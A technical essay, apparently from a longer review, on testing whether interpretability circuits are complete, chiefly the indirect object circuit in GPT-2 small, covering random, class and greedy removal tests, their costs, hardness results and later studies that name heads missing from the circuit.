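Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili used only class removals in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025). They trained GPT-2 small further on the indirect object task, for 1 to 100 passes through the data, and looked for the circuit again each time. After three passes, the model's logit difference had risen from 3.56 to 11.56, and the new circuit's was 11.50. They report completeness scores only in charts, for this circuit and for two others from models they had trained on corrupted data and then retrained on the original task.

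Class removals alone are a weak check on these models because the extra training changed how the classes overlap. Head 10.10, a backup in the original model, behaved like a regular name mover after three training passes. The models also got better, up to a point, at compensating for the loss of name mover 9.9. Chhabra and colleagues suspect that training created more backup heads. If so, removing the name movers and known backups together would be a better test for missing backups than removing either class alone.

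*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) still used random subsets, along with greedy ones and whole groups of heads. It studied how the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 learns a false rule from examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and then answers "7" to "3+3=". The proposed circuit has 18 heads. The score is the logit of the ordinary answer minus the logit of the off-by-one answer, so it is negative when the model follows the false rule.

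The full model scored −1.26 and the circuit 0.56. Since the model scores 7.17 when the examples are ordinary sums, the study counts the circuit as recovering 78.4% of the model's behaviour. But the circuit's average score is positive, which means it slightly favours the ordinary answer, while the model favours the off-by-one answer. After most removals, the model still leaned a little more towards the off-by-one answer than the circuit did, and the study calls the circuit "partially complete".

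Its group removals show the opposite kind of saturation. Knocking out all the heads that carry the "add one" rule, or all those that gather information from the examples, sent both the model and the circuit back to ordinary addition. This supports the proposed role of these heads, but the removals could reveal little about other parts missing from the circuit, because both systems had already stopped doing the task.

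The study then added each outside head to the intact circuit. Six heads noticeably raised the recovered share, and adding all six brought it to 89%. Another head noticeably lowered it. Four of these seven heads had attention patterns like those of the "add one" heads. Adding the six heads closes part of the faithfulness gap, but a search that leaves the circuit intact can't find a component that matters only after something else is removed.

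Two other groups remove the whole circuit instead of sampling subsets. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) calls random sampling an unreliable approximation of the completeness criterion, and Chen and colleagues repeat the concern about testing too few subsets. The calculations above support their criticism of random draws, but it doesn't apply to the original test as a whole, because Wang and colleagues also ran a search.

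Some recent papers use random sets as controls instead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit outperforms all 100 of its random sets. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* uses random sets of heads in the same way. It judges completeness by whether the named heads can perform the task alone and whether they still matter on new prompts, without removing subsets from both the circuit and the model. Outperforming a random set shows that the chosen components matter more than arbitrary ones, but it doesn't show whether the circuit is missing others.

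### Drawing better samples

A tester can keep random draws simple and still improve them by controlling how many heads they remove. Suppose each head goes into K with probability q instead of one half. The chance of removing r particular heads and keeping s others is then q^r(1 − q)^s, which is highest when q = r/(r + s).

With three heads to remove and four to keep, the best choice of q only raises the chance from 1 in 128 to 1 in 119. With three to remove and ten to keep, it raises the chance from 1 in 8,192 to about 1 in 1,120. Smaller draws therefore help most when a gap depends on much of the circuit staying intact. Spreading the draws over a range of sizes makes sense because the tester doesn't know r and s in advance.

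For a 26-head circuit, a reasonable plan might be:

1. Remove every single head and every pair. There are 351 of these, so no sampling is needed.
2. For each size from 3 to 13, draw 59 subsets of exactly that size, for a total of 649. The largest of 59 gaps has a 95% chance of falling in the top 5% for its size.
3. Remove every combination of whole classes. Seven classes give 127 combinations, including the seven classes on their own.

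This comes to about 1,100 removals and 2,250 runs, far more than the 34 runs for ten random draws and seven classes but a tiny fraction of 134 million. On a larger model, the tester could cut the number of draws per size and keep the class combinations, which need few runs when there are few classes. The four groups in the entity-tracking circuits have only 15 combinations, and Prakash and colleagues tested four of them.

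Combining whole classes still misses sets that contain one or two heads from each of several classes, like those the greedy search found. To cover some of these, the tester can pick two or three classes at random, remove part of each and leave the other classes whole. This concentrates the damage on a few steps, so the rest of the mechanism is more likely to keep working. For a large class, it also helps to remove a tenth, a quarter, a half and then all of it. In FLoat-7B, for example, this would show how much of Group A must be removed before the circuit and the model diverge.

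For each size and each kind of class combination, the report should give the largest, 95th-percentile and median gaps, and the number of draws. It should also list the heads in the subset with the largest gap so that others can repeat the removal. A single average over all draws would be hard to interpret, because the plan includes far more small subsets than a uniform draw would.

When a tester measures many gaps, the largest is partly due to chance. Even if every true gap were zero, about three of 1,100 measurements would be more than three standard errors from zero. The tester should therefore measure the worst subsets again on new prompts and report the new scores of both the circuit and the model, along with the gap. A gap of 0.10 between accuracies of 0.11 and 0.01 can mean that the removal left neither able to do the task, whereas the same gap between 0.68 and 0.58 shows that the model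 can still do something the circuit can't.

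## Searching for the subset that separates circuit from model

A search uses each result to choose the next removal, whereas with random draws and class removals the tester chooses the subsets before seeing any results. Wang and colleagues used a search to build the subset K one head at a time. They found gaps of up to 87% of the full model's score in a circuit that had looked complete under both of the other methods, which require less computation.

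### The greedy procedure

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues set out these steps:

1. Start with K empty.
2. Draw k candidates at random from the circuit heads that are not yet in K.
3. Score the effect of adding each candidate to K, and add the one with the largest effect.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 N times.

They used k = 10 for the 26-head circuit and k = 5 for the naive 13-head circuit. Both values are 38% of the circuit's heads, chosen so that chance would play a similar part in both searches. They ran the procedure ten times and kept the five sets with the highest incompleteness scores.

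The ten runs differ because each step considers only a random sample of the remaining heads. If every step considered all of them, each run would make the same choices and end with the same set. With ten candidates drawn from 26 heads, the first step's sample includes the best head only 38% of the time.

The five sets could come from any point in a run, not just its end. Saturation can shrink the gap as K grows, so a run may reach its best set several steps before it stops.

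Wang and colleagues don't give N. One of the sets they list has seven heads, so N was at least seven. The number of sets is also unclear, because they describe their plot as showing ten greedy sets but report keeping five and list four.

### Two different selection rules

There is a more serious discrepancy in step 3. In the main text, Wang and colleagues write that they added heads to maximise the incompleteness score. But their printed algorithm picks the candidate v that maximises

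|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

where K ∪ {v} is K with v added. This is how much removing v changes the circuit's own score, and it is the same quantity they use to test minimality. The full model plays no part in it. If they ran the algorithm as printed, the model's score mattered only at the end, when they chose which sets to keep.

The two rules can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a circuit has three heads: *s* carries a signal that the other two need, *a* adds 2 to the score, and *c* adds 1. A backup outside the circuit replaces *a* if *a* is removed, but it also needs the signal from *s*.

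| Head removed first | F(C \ K) | F(M \ K) | Change in circuit's score | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The incompleteness rule removes a and finds the missing backup. The printed rule removes s, after which both scores stay at zero whatever else is removed. If candidates are drawn at random, the printed rule can also find the backup, since a run that does not draw s will remove a first.

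The minimality test's figures illustrate how the printed rule would choose among three heads of the real circuit. Removing name mover 9.9 lowers the circuit's score by 0.36, from 2.62 to 2.26. Removing negative name mover 11.10 raises it by 0.51, and removing the other negative head, 10.7, raises it by 0.65. Among these three, the printed rule would choose 10.7 because it picks the largest change, whether a rise or a fall. With 10.7 gone, removing 11.10 raises the score by another 0.80. Applying the incompleteness rule would also require the full model's score after each removal.

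It is unclear from the published descriptions which rule produced the reported sets. The experiment code is in *Easy-Transformer*, a repository from Redwood Research, the organisation behind the paper. The place to check is completeness.py, which the repository's documentation lists as the file that implements the completeness functions. The number of heads in the circuit also differs between versions of the paper. The abstract of the 2023 conference paper by Wang and colleagues gives 28, not 26.

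The incompleteness rule is the natural default for a new test because it optimises the quantity of interest, but it can miss removals after which the circuit scores much higher than the model. The 26-head circuit starts with D(∅) = 0.46, so the model scores higher than the circuit before any removal, and a search that maximises the absolute gap will tend to widen that difference. To reverse it, the search may first have to pass through sets with a gap near zero, which it will reject. Running the search twice, once to maximise D(K) and once to minimise it, avoids this.

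### What the search costs

Under the printed rule, each candidate needs one run over the prompts, to score the circuit without K and v. Ranking the sets afterwards takes one more run per step, to score the full model. The incompleteness rule needs both scores for every candidate. Taking N = 7:

| | Printed rule | Incompleteness rule |
|---|---|---|
| One search with k = 10 | N(k + 1) = 77 runs | 2Nk = 140 runs |
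| Ten searches | 770 | 1,400 |
| One search that tries every remaining head | 168 | 322 |

These totals exclude the two runs that score the intact circuit and model. The last row shows that a single search over all the remaining heads takes less than a quarter as many runs as ten searches with random candidates, so a tester can reasonably do both.

Considering every candidate takes more compute as the circuit grows. Seven steps on the 175-head entity-tracking circuits would take about 2,400 runs under the incompleteness rule. The search can become impractical when the candidates are individual neurons. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searches for small sufficient circuits in models based on the wiring of a fly's nervous system. One of its circuits had 2,416 removable neurons, and scoring each of them for a single greedy step would have exceeded the whole compute budget.

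### When the first step is blind

Greedy search works well when each correct removal widens the gap a little. It can fail when nothing shows until several heads are gone.

Suppose heads a₁ and a₂ do the same job, either one is enough, and a backup outside the circuit takes over only when both are removed.

| Removed subset K | F(C \ K) | F(M \ K) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| a₁ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
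| a₂ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| a₁ and a₂ | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If removing any other single head lowers both scores equally, every candidate has a gap of zero at the first step, so the gaps give no basis for choosing a₁ or a₂. In a real model, exact ties are unlikely, and noise and small irrelevant differences would determine which head is removed. The gaps become useful only after the search has removed one of the pair by chance.

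The printed rule also fails here, because removing a₁ alone doesn't change the circuit's score. But it would succeed if a₁ and a₂ each added 1.5. Removing one would then lower both the circuit's and the model's scores to 1.5, leaving the gap at zero but changing the circuit's score. If no other head had a larger effect, the printed rule would remove a₁ and then a₂, although it isn't better than the other rule in every case.

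We can estimate how often the original settings would overcome this problem for a 26-head circuit, with k = 10, N = 7, the incompleteness rule and ties broken at random. We assume the gap is zero unless certain heads have been removed and four others, such as the S-inhibition heads, remain.

| Heads that must all be gone | Chance that one search finds the gap | Chance in ten searches |
|---|---|---|
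| 2 | 21% | 90% |
| 3 | 5% | 42% |
| 4 | 1% | 11% |

Repeating the search works for a hidden pair but not for a hidden group of four. With the same 1,400 runs, the tester could make 700 uniform random draws, which would find the three-head gap 99.6% of the time. When greedy search has nothing to guide it, it samples subsets less effectively than random draws do. A tester should therefore still make some random draws, even after running a search.

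Chen and colleagues found that redundancy makes circuit-finding methods miss OR partners. The same redundancy can therefore keep a greedy completeness test from detecting the omission.

### Ways around the blind spot

The most common remedy so far is to restart the search. Wang and colleagues ran ten searches with random candidates. *LAWFUL* (2026) uses a similar idea to find circuits. It adds components greedily, then tries deleting them in eight random orders and keeps the smallest circuit that results. This guarantees only that no single component added since the previous stage can still be removed, not that the circuit is the smallest possible.

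Testing every subset up to a chosen size ensures that the search misses none in that range. A 26-head circuit has 2,951 subsets of one to three heads, which take 5,902 runs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) enumerated sets of up to three components in small vision models to find "blocking sets", whose removal from the full model stops it from matching its original behaviour. They used these sets to estimate how small a faithful circuit could be. Their work shows that enumeration is practical on small networks, but they didn't use it to compare a damaged circuit with a damaged model.

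Several other remedies are standard in optimisation but remain proposals for the completeness test:

- **Pair moves** let the search add two heads at once. The first step then has 325 pairs to try, and finds a₁ and a₂ immediately. The best pairs can also serve as starting points for ordinary greedy searches.
- **Swaps** replace one head in K with one outside it. For a five-head K, there are 105 possible swaps. They can undo an early mistake, such as removing a head that the missing backup needs.
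- **Beam search** keeps several partial sets at each step instead of one. It doesn't remove the blindness at the first step. If it keeps ten of the 26 single heads at random, it has a 63% chance of keeping a₁ or a₂.
- **Learned masks** give each head a weight between 0 and 1 that blends its normal output with its average, and adjust all the weights together to increase the gap. A search that starts with every head fully on can still miss a₁ and a₂, because turning one of them down slightly changes nothing. Partial weights also aren't knockouts, so the tester must round them to 0 or 1 and score the resulting K again.

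For a circuit of this size, a sensible order is to enumerate all singles and pairs, start greedy searches from the most promising ones, and then try swaps on the best few sets. Triples are worth adding if the budget allows.

### Rescoring the winner on fresh prompts

The largest gap that any search finds is only a lower bound on the worst gap, because an untested subset could have a larger one. This bound holds only for the prompts used in the search, since picking the largest of many measured gaps also selects for noise.

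The size of this effect depends on the number of prompts. Variengien puts the standard deviation of the logit difference at about 30% of its mean, or roughly 1.07 for GPT-2 small, and suspects that different names trigger different internal structures. An average over 100 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.11. If the circuit and model had independent errors of that size, the standard error of the gap between them would be 0.15. Among 700 candidates with a true gap of zero and independent errors, the largest measured gap would average about 0.5, or 14% of the full model's score. With 10,000 prompts, the largest gap would average about 0.05.

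In practice the errors are correlated, because the runs share prompts and many of the subsets overlap, so the inflation should be smaller. Noise of this size couldn't produce a gap of 87%, but it could easily reorder the leading subsets or make a complete circuit look slightly incomplete.

When rescoring the winning K on new prompts, the tester should also draw new reference prompts for the averages, because the averages have sampling error too. If the new gap is 1.20 with a standard error of 0.05, subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives 1.12, a 95% lower bound on the gap for this K and therefore on the worst gap. If the tester rescores five sets and reports the largest gap, a cautious bound subtracts 2.33 standard errors instead, to account for this further selection.

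*ApproxBrain* rescored its search results on 40 held-out replicates and reported one-sided bounds. It also compared the search with random removals of the same number of neurons. On one model of the fly's nerve cord, the search did no better than random removal, because the damage depended almost entirely on how many neurons were removed. The same control would be useful for K. If random subsets of the same size have gaps as large as the winning subset's, we can't conclude much from which heads the winning subset contains.

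New prompts can't correct a flaw in the knockout method. *FlyHack* (2026) searched models of the fly's visual system for small sets of connections that could reproduce a model's response to moving patterns with all other connections switched off. When the switched-off connections were replaced with zeros, greedy search found no adequate set of up to 60 connections in any of ten models. When they were replaced with averages taken from the same stimulus, it succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of those sets contained any path from the light sensors to the output, because the replacement values themselves carried information about the response.

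A search for K could exploit a similar leak. If the stored averages contain information about the right name, the search will favour the removals that use this information most, and the resulting gap will persist on new prompts from the same templates. Repeating the selected removal with another kind of ablation helps to expose the leak, although the two results could also differ because the ablations define different tasks.

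### Hardness and guarantees

No efficient search can find the worst subset in every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved similar hardness results for many problems about circuits in multi-layer perceptrons. For example, finding a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the model on a single input is NP-hard, and it remains hard for shallow networks. For many of the problems, even finding an approximate answer is intractable.

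One of their problems, deciding whether a behaviour survives the removal of any set of neurons below a given size, closely resembles the completeness search. But that search compares two damaged systems, whereas this problem involves only one, so the search needs a separate argument.

Finding a subset K whose removal separates the circuit from the model is NP-hard, because it can require finding values that satisfy an arbitrary logical formula. For any formula with n true-or-false variables, we can build a network whose circuit has n parts that always output 1, and whose complement computes the formula from those outputs and writes the result, 1 or 0, as the score. Under zero ablation, removing a part switches its variable from true to false. The circuit alone always scores 0, so its score differs from the full model's by 1 exactly when the parts left after removing K make the formula true.

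This worst-case result concerns networks built for the purpose, so it doesn't mean that the search is hard on a particular small circuit. Current hardware could probably test every subset of Wang and colleagues' circuit, though they call this computationally intractable. The 134 million runs of GPT-2 small, each on 100 prompts of about 20 tokens, would take roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, or five to six days on one processor that sustains 10¹⁴ per second. That would give the exact worst gap for those prompts, and the tester could then rescore the subsets with the largest gaps on many more prompts. Every extra head doubles the work, so the method is out of reach for the 72-head circuit in Llama-7B, which has about 5 × 10²¹ subsets.

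If the completeness gap has the right structure, a search could be reliable without testing every subset. A standard theorem guarantees that greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best score for a given number of items, provided that adding an item never lowers the score and that each item adds less as the set grows. The completeness gap can violate both conditions, because saturation makes it shrink as the set grows and removing a₂ has more effect once a₁ is gone.

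Hadad and colleagues studied the corresponding problem for greedy circuit discovery, which starts from the full model and deletes components as long as the rest remains faithful, but can stop too early. In one of their toy examples, three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the model combines them with exclusive-or, so the two copies of x₁ cancel. Deleting either copy alone makes the answer wrong, although deleting both would leave it correct. Greedy deletion reaches a circuit with no removable subset if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If completeness had the equivalent property, so that removing more heads could never shrink the gap, the search would be unnecessary because the worst K would always be the whole circuit.

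Hadad and colleagues also used formal verification to prove that a circuit stays within a set distance of the model over a continuous region of inputs. On four image datasets, every verified circuit held over the whole region, compared with 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits checked only on sampled inputs. The proofs took an average of 3 to 50 minutes per circuit, depending on the dataset, whereas the sampled checks took less than a second. Other proofs covered a range of replacement values, and only 33% to 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed faithful over that range.

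These guarantees apply to the intact circuit, where K is empty. In principle, the same technique could bound the difference between C \ K and M \ K for a chosen K, but each K would need its own proof. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

### Searching over prompts instead

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use "adversarial" for a different test, in which they leave the circuit intact and look for the prompts on which it differs most from the model. They examine the worst cases in a random sample rather than optimising the prompts.

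Besides the indirect object circuit, they tested two others. One completes a range of years with a later year. Its largest KL divergence was 5.31, against a mean of 2.09, and in its ten worst cases its most likely answer still matched the model's. The other predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. Its largest divergence was 12.07, against a mean of 3.91. Seven of its ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt, which pushed the circuit towards the parameter name "file".

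When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso repeated the indirect object test with replacement prompts that kept the original place and object, the average divergence fell, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. On some of these prompts, the circuit confidently repeated the subject or gave a name from the replacement prompt, while the model answered correctly.

Searching over prompts and searching over sets of heads to remove find different omissions. The right prompt can reveal a missing head that acts only when the sentence mentions a kiss, even if the tester removes nothing. But no prompt will reveal a backup head that acts only after the name movers are gone until the tester removes them.

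Searching over prompts and searching over subsets also support different conclusions. Prompts come from a distribution, so a random sample can put an upper bound on how often the circuit fails by more than a given amount. Subsets have no natural distribution, and completeness must hold for every subset. A prompt on which the circuit and model disagree doesn't need to be rescored, because the model gives the same output each time it runs on that prompt with the same replacement values. The disagreement is therefore a real counterexample, not a sampling error.

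Every run in a search over K already produces a score for each prompt, so examining individual prompts as well takes little extra computation. For each of the best subsets, a tester can record the prompts with the largest gaps and look for a common feature, such as a particular object or the order of the names. If there is one, the tester can check whether it matters by comparing new prompts with and without it. This could reveal a backup that works only in certain contexts.

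## What the search found in the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues present each circuit's completeness results in a scatter plot. Each point represents a removed subset K, with the damaged circuit's score F(C \ K) on the horizontal axis and the damaged model's score F(M \ K) on the vertical axis. The two scores are equal on the diagonal, and a point's vertical distance from the diagonal is its incompleteness score. The model scores higher than the circuit at points above the diagonal and lower at points below it.

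"Interpretability in the Wild" plots the results of removing the empty set, ten random subsets, the functional classes and the greedy sets from both the 26-head circuit and the full model. Removing any of the random subsets or classes gave only a small gap between the two scores, which suggested to the researchers that the circuit was complete. Removing the greedy sets gave gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original score of 3.56. The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. Removing a few well-chosen heads can make the two scores differ by about as much as the intact circuit's entire score.

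In their text, Wang and colleagues give the direction of the gap only for the naive 13-head circuit, where the model scores higher than the circuit. The gaps found by the greedy search are probably in the same direction. One of the published sets contains no negative name movers, so removing that set shouldn't raise the circuit's score much. For the circuit to then outscore the model by about 3, the model would have to score about zero or prefer the wrong name, even though it would still have every head left in the circuit and 118 others. The direction is less certain for sets that include both negative name movers, because the circuit scores 4.07 without those two.

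### The four published sets

An appendix lists four of the greedy sets, without their scores. Here each head is sorted by its class:

| Set | Previous token | Duplicate token | Induction | S-inhibition | Name mover | Negative | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | – | 5.5, 5.8 | – | 9.6, 9.9 | – | – |
| B | 4.11 | – | 5.8 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | – |
| C | 2.2, 4.11 | – | 5.5 | – | – | 10.7 | – |
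| D | 2.2 | 3.0 | 5.8 | – | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 11.2 |

Wang and colleagues call the sets "usually not semantically interpretable" because they mix heads from several classes, and leave investigating them to future work.

However, every set contains at least one previous token head and at least one induction head, which together form one of the circuit's routes for detecting that "John" has occurred before. If heads outside the circuit also detect the repetition, the full model would still have that information after the removal, while the circuit would have lost much of it. The model would then outperform the circuit by a large margin.

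Wang and colleagues' own measurements are consistent with the existence of such heads. They ran GPT-2 small on random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how strongly each head attends from a token to its earlier copy. Two of the circuit's duplicate token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, are among the top three. The circuit's other duplicate token head, 0.10, does not show this pattern on the test, so the remaining head in the top three must be one that the circuit doesn't list as a duplicate token head. On the corresponding measure for induction, heads 5.5 and 6.9 are among the top five.

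Four sets are too few to establish this explanation. If four sets of the same sizes were drawn at random, all four would contain both previous token heads and induction heads only about once in 500 tries. But that figure overstates the evidence, because this is one of many patterns that a reader might have noticed after seeing the sets. The seven classes of head form 21 pairs, for example. Also, if the search followed the printed algorithm, it picked heads for their effect on the circuit's own score, so it would have favoured important previous token and induction heads whether or not the model has substitutes for them.

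The same doubt applies to the negative name movers, which appear in three of the four sets. Removing them has a large effect on the circuit's score, so the printed rule would tend to choose them. Their removal could also widen a gap that has another cause. Suppose the damaged model still favors "Mary", the right name, while the damaged circuit doesn't distinguish between the names. Removing a negative head raises the model's score, because the head mostly lowers the logit of "Mary", but it changes the circuit's score little, because there the head lowers both names' logits about equally. The head's presence in K would then not be evidence that the circuit is missing other negative heads.

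Set C is the most instructive. Removing only heads 2.2 and 4.11, the entire previous token class, gave a small gap, but adding 10.7 and 5.5 put the set among those with the highest scores.

Chen and colleagues' graphs of this task suggest where substitutes might be. OR gates in the graphs usually join two functions in nearby layers, whereas ADDER gates tend to combine early layers with late ones. If the same holds for heads outside the circuit, the best place to look for a substitute for the layer 5 induction heads is within a layer or two of them. But this is only a tendency, and the automated search that produced the graphs has its own trouble with redundancy.

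### The naive circuit scores about as badly

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues ran the same tests on the naive circuit. It contains:

- the three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0
- the four S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10
- two induction heads, presumably 5.5 and 6.9, since 5.8 and 5.9 are the "fuzzy" ones
- two duplicate token heads, presumably 0.1 and 3.0 for the same reason
- the two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11

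Random and class removals easily show that the smaller circuit is incomplete, while the larger circuit passes both tests. With greedy search, however, Wang and colleagues report similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits.

The worst gap is a poor scale for ranking circuits, so it can't establish that the extra 13 heads achieved nothing. A damaged circuit that can no longer tell the names apart scores about zero, so the gap can't be much larger than the damaged model's score. The intact model scores 3.56, and a gap of 3.09 is already close to that. Two circuits can both have worst gaps near the limit even if one fails after almost any damage and the other fails only after a particular combination of removals.

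The two searches also covered different removals. K must be a subset of the circuit being tested, so there are 8,192 possible choices of K for the naive circuit and 67 million for the larger one. K can include the negative heads only in the larger circuit, and removing them can raise the model's score and with it the largest possible gap. Adding missing heads to a circuit may therefore leave the worst gap unchanged or even increase it.

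A fairer comparison would remove the same sets of heads from both circuits. Every subset of the naive circuit is also a subset of the larger one, so a tester could score the model and both circuits with each of the 8,192 subsets removed. That takes 24,576 runs, or about a minute and a half at the speed assumed earlier for the full enumeration. The results would show how often each circuit is closer to the model and by how much. It would also help to report the smallest number of heads whose removal produces a gap of, say, half the model's score. If removing one head is enough for the naive circuit but four must be removed from the larger one, the larger one is the better account, even if their worst gaps are equal.

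The greedy result refutes the claim that the 26 heads are complete, but it gives little reason to prefer one incomplete circuit to another. Here, the tests that need less computation were better for comparing incomplete circuits.

### A discrepancy between the paper's numbers

The paper's statement that every class removal gave a small gap can be checked for one class, the name movers, and figures elsewhere in the paper are hard to reconcile with it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. If this refers to the full model, as the context suggests, the model still scored about 3.38. In the table of minimality results, the circuit scores 2.11 after the same removal. The gap would be 1.27, or 36% of the intact model's score.

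But that table also lists the untouched circuit at 2.62, while the headline figure is 3.10. By the table's numbers, 0.94 of the gap existed before any removal, and removing the name movers added only 0.33. If the circuit really starts at 3.10 and loses the same 0.51, it ends at 2.59 and the gap is 0.79, or 22%.

There is also some doubt about what the 5% describes. The sentence that reports it includes the phrase "the circuit still worked", but the 5% doesn't match the table's result for the 26-head circuit, whose score falls by 19% when the name movers are removed.

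Other groups have since measured the circuit's score. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives 3.24 for its version of the circuit and 4.11 for the model. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) gives 3.119 for the circuit and 3.484 for the model.

| Measurement | Circuit | Model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
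| Wang and colleagues, main text | 3.10 | 3.56 | 87% |
| Wang and colleagues, minimality table | 2.62 | 3.56 | 74% |
| *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* | 3.24 | 4.11 | 79% |
| *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* | 3.12 | 3.48 | 90% |

The last row supports the headline figure. The 79% is harder to compare, because that version splits each head into its query, key and value inputs and keeps only 1,041 specified edges. The model's own score also differs between rows, so the prompts were not the same. One possible explanation for the table's lower figure is that the percentage depends on the number of prompts behind each average, as Miller and colleagues found. Another is a different version of the code.

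The discrepancy therefore remains unresolved, and 1.27 shouldn't count as a measured incompleteness score. Resolving the discrepancy would take four runs, scoring the circuit and the model each with and without the name movers, using the same prompts and averages.

A large gap here also wouldn't show that the missing heads had been inactive before the removal. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually varied the strength of a signal in this circuit instead of deleting it. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach responded in proportion to the change, and all seven were already counteracting the signal in the intact model.

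### A stricter test of the wiring

Variengien later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research. The researcher states a hypothesis about which information each component uses, then replaces everything else with activations from other prompts. If the hypothesis covers everything that matters, the model should perform about as well as before.

In the first experiment, Variengien left the circuit's heads connected as in the paper's diagram, with connections separated by query, key, value and position, and allowed every MLP along those paths. The scrubbed model's logit difference averaged 1.854, about 50% of the original. The second, stricter experiment kept only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit and tied the name movers' keys and values to the first MLP at the two names. The average fell to 0.831, or 22% of the original.

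The spread across prompts was very wide. Variengien reports standard deviations of 57 percentage points for the first experiment and 64 for the second. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model prefers the wrong name on about one prompt in five in the first experiment and on more than a third in the second. (The raw standard deviation is given as 2.127 both times, but 64% of the original score would be about 2.4, so one of the figures for the second experiment is probably a slip.)

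These results are not completeness scores, because Variengien did not remove any subset K from the circuit. They also don't separate the possible causes of the lost score, which include heads missing from the circuit, connections missing from the diagram, and replacement activations that carry the wrong names. Still, losing half the score under the more permissive hypothesis is hard to reconcile with a nearly complete account of how the heads work together. The further drop in the second experiment suggests that indirect paths, including those through MLPs, contribute substantially to performance on the task.

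### Heads that later studies have named

Several later studies identify heads outside the 26 that seem to take part in the task, including some plausible substitutes for the heads that detect the repeated name. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected all 144 heads using sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's output into separate features. They classify head 0.5 as a duplicate token head and head 5.1 as an induction head, and neither is in the circuit.

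Head 0.5 is a better candidate than 5.1. Kissane and colleagues found that 5.1 specialises in longer repeats. Its induction score averaged 0.55 on text where at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, but only 0.05 when they changed the text so that just one token matched. Head 5.5 still scored 0.43 on the changed text. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the only match is the single token "John", so 5.1 probably does little there.

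*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced features through GPT-2 small on two example sentences. It links the previous token step to heads 2.2, 3.2 and 4.1, and the S-inhibition step to heads 7.3, 7.6 and 8.10. Three of these heads, 3.2, 4.1 and 7.6, are not in the circuit. But two sentences are weak evidence, and 4.1 could be a misprint for 4.11.

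In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) worked backwards from the three name movers, using 256 prompts, to find which earlier heads had written the part of the residual stream that each later head responds to. The trace contains redundant paths, with dense connections among heads in layers 7 to 9. It also includes two very active heads that earlier work had not discussed. Head 2.8 attends to the verb ("gave" in the example) and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6. Head 4.3 attends to the final preposition and the word before it.

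Franco and Crovella also found that removing the signals that heads 0.9 and 0.11 send to later heads noticeably changed the model's score, and that removing both sets of signals had a larger effect than removing either one. Neither head is in the 26. These interventions are stronger evidence than an attention pattern because they show an effect on the answer. When Franco and Crovella kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads in their trace were in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the trace recovered 69% of that circuit. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in prompts, or from heads with real but small effects.

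Two different methods identified head 6.1, which makes it one of the more credible omissions from the circuit. *Talking Heads* (2024) compared the weights of earlier heads with those that determine where name mover 9.9 attends, and found strong connections from 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3. He and colleagues ranked heads by their influence on the indirect object task, and their top 14 for GPT-2 small include 6.1, 9.3 and 9.5, all outside the circuit. However, weights show only that two heads could communicate, and a head can influence the answer without being essential to it. Three S-inhibition heads among He and colleagues' 14 are enough to carry the answer from one prompt to another.

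Indirect evidence suggests that the circuit is missing heads in the first three layers. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* examined prompts in which both names occur twice. In the full model, duplicate token head 3.0 attends about equally to the two repeats, but in the circuit alone it attends more to the repeated subject. Head 3.0 is in layer 3, so only layers 0 to 2 can affect it. If the MLPs stay in place, the change must come from knocking out other heads in those layers. Either some of those heads normally influence 3.0, or the average outputs that replace theirs distort its input.

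A completeness test of this kind would not detect some omissions. Kissane and colleagues found that the signal about which name is repeated depends heavily on whether that name first appears before or after the word "and". They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". Relative to zeroing those outputs, 93% of the logit difference survived. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% survived.

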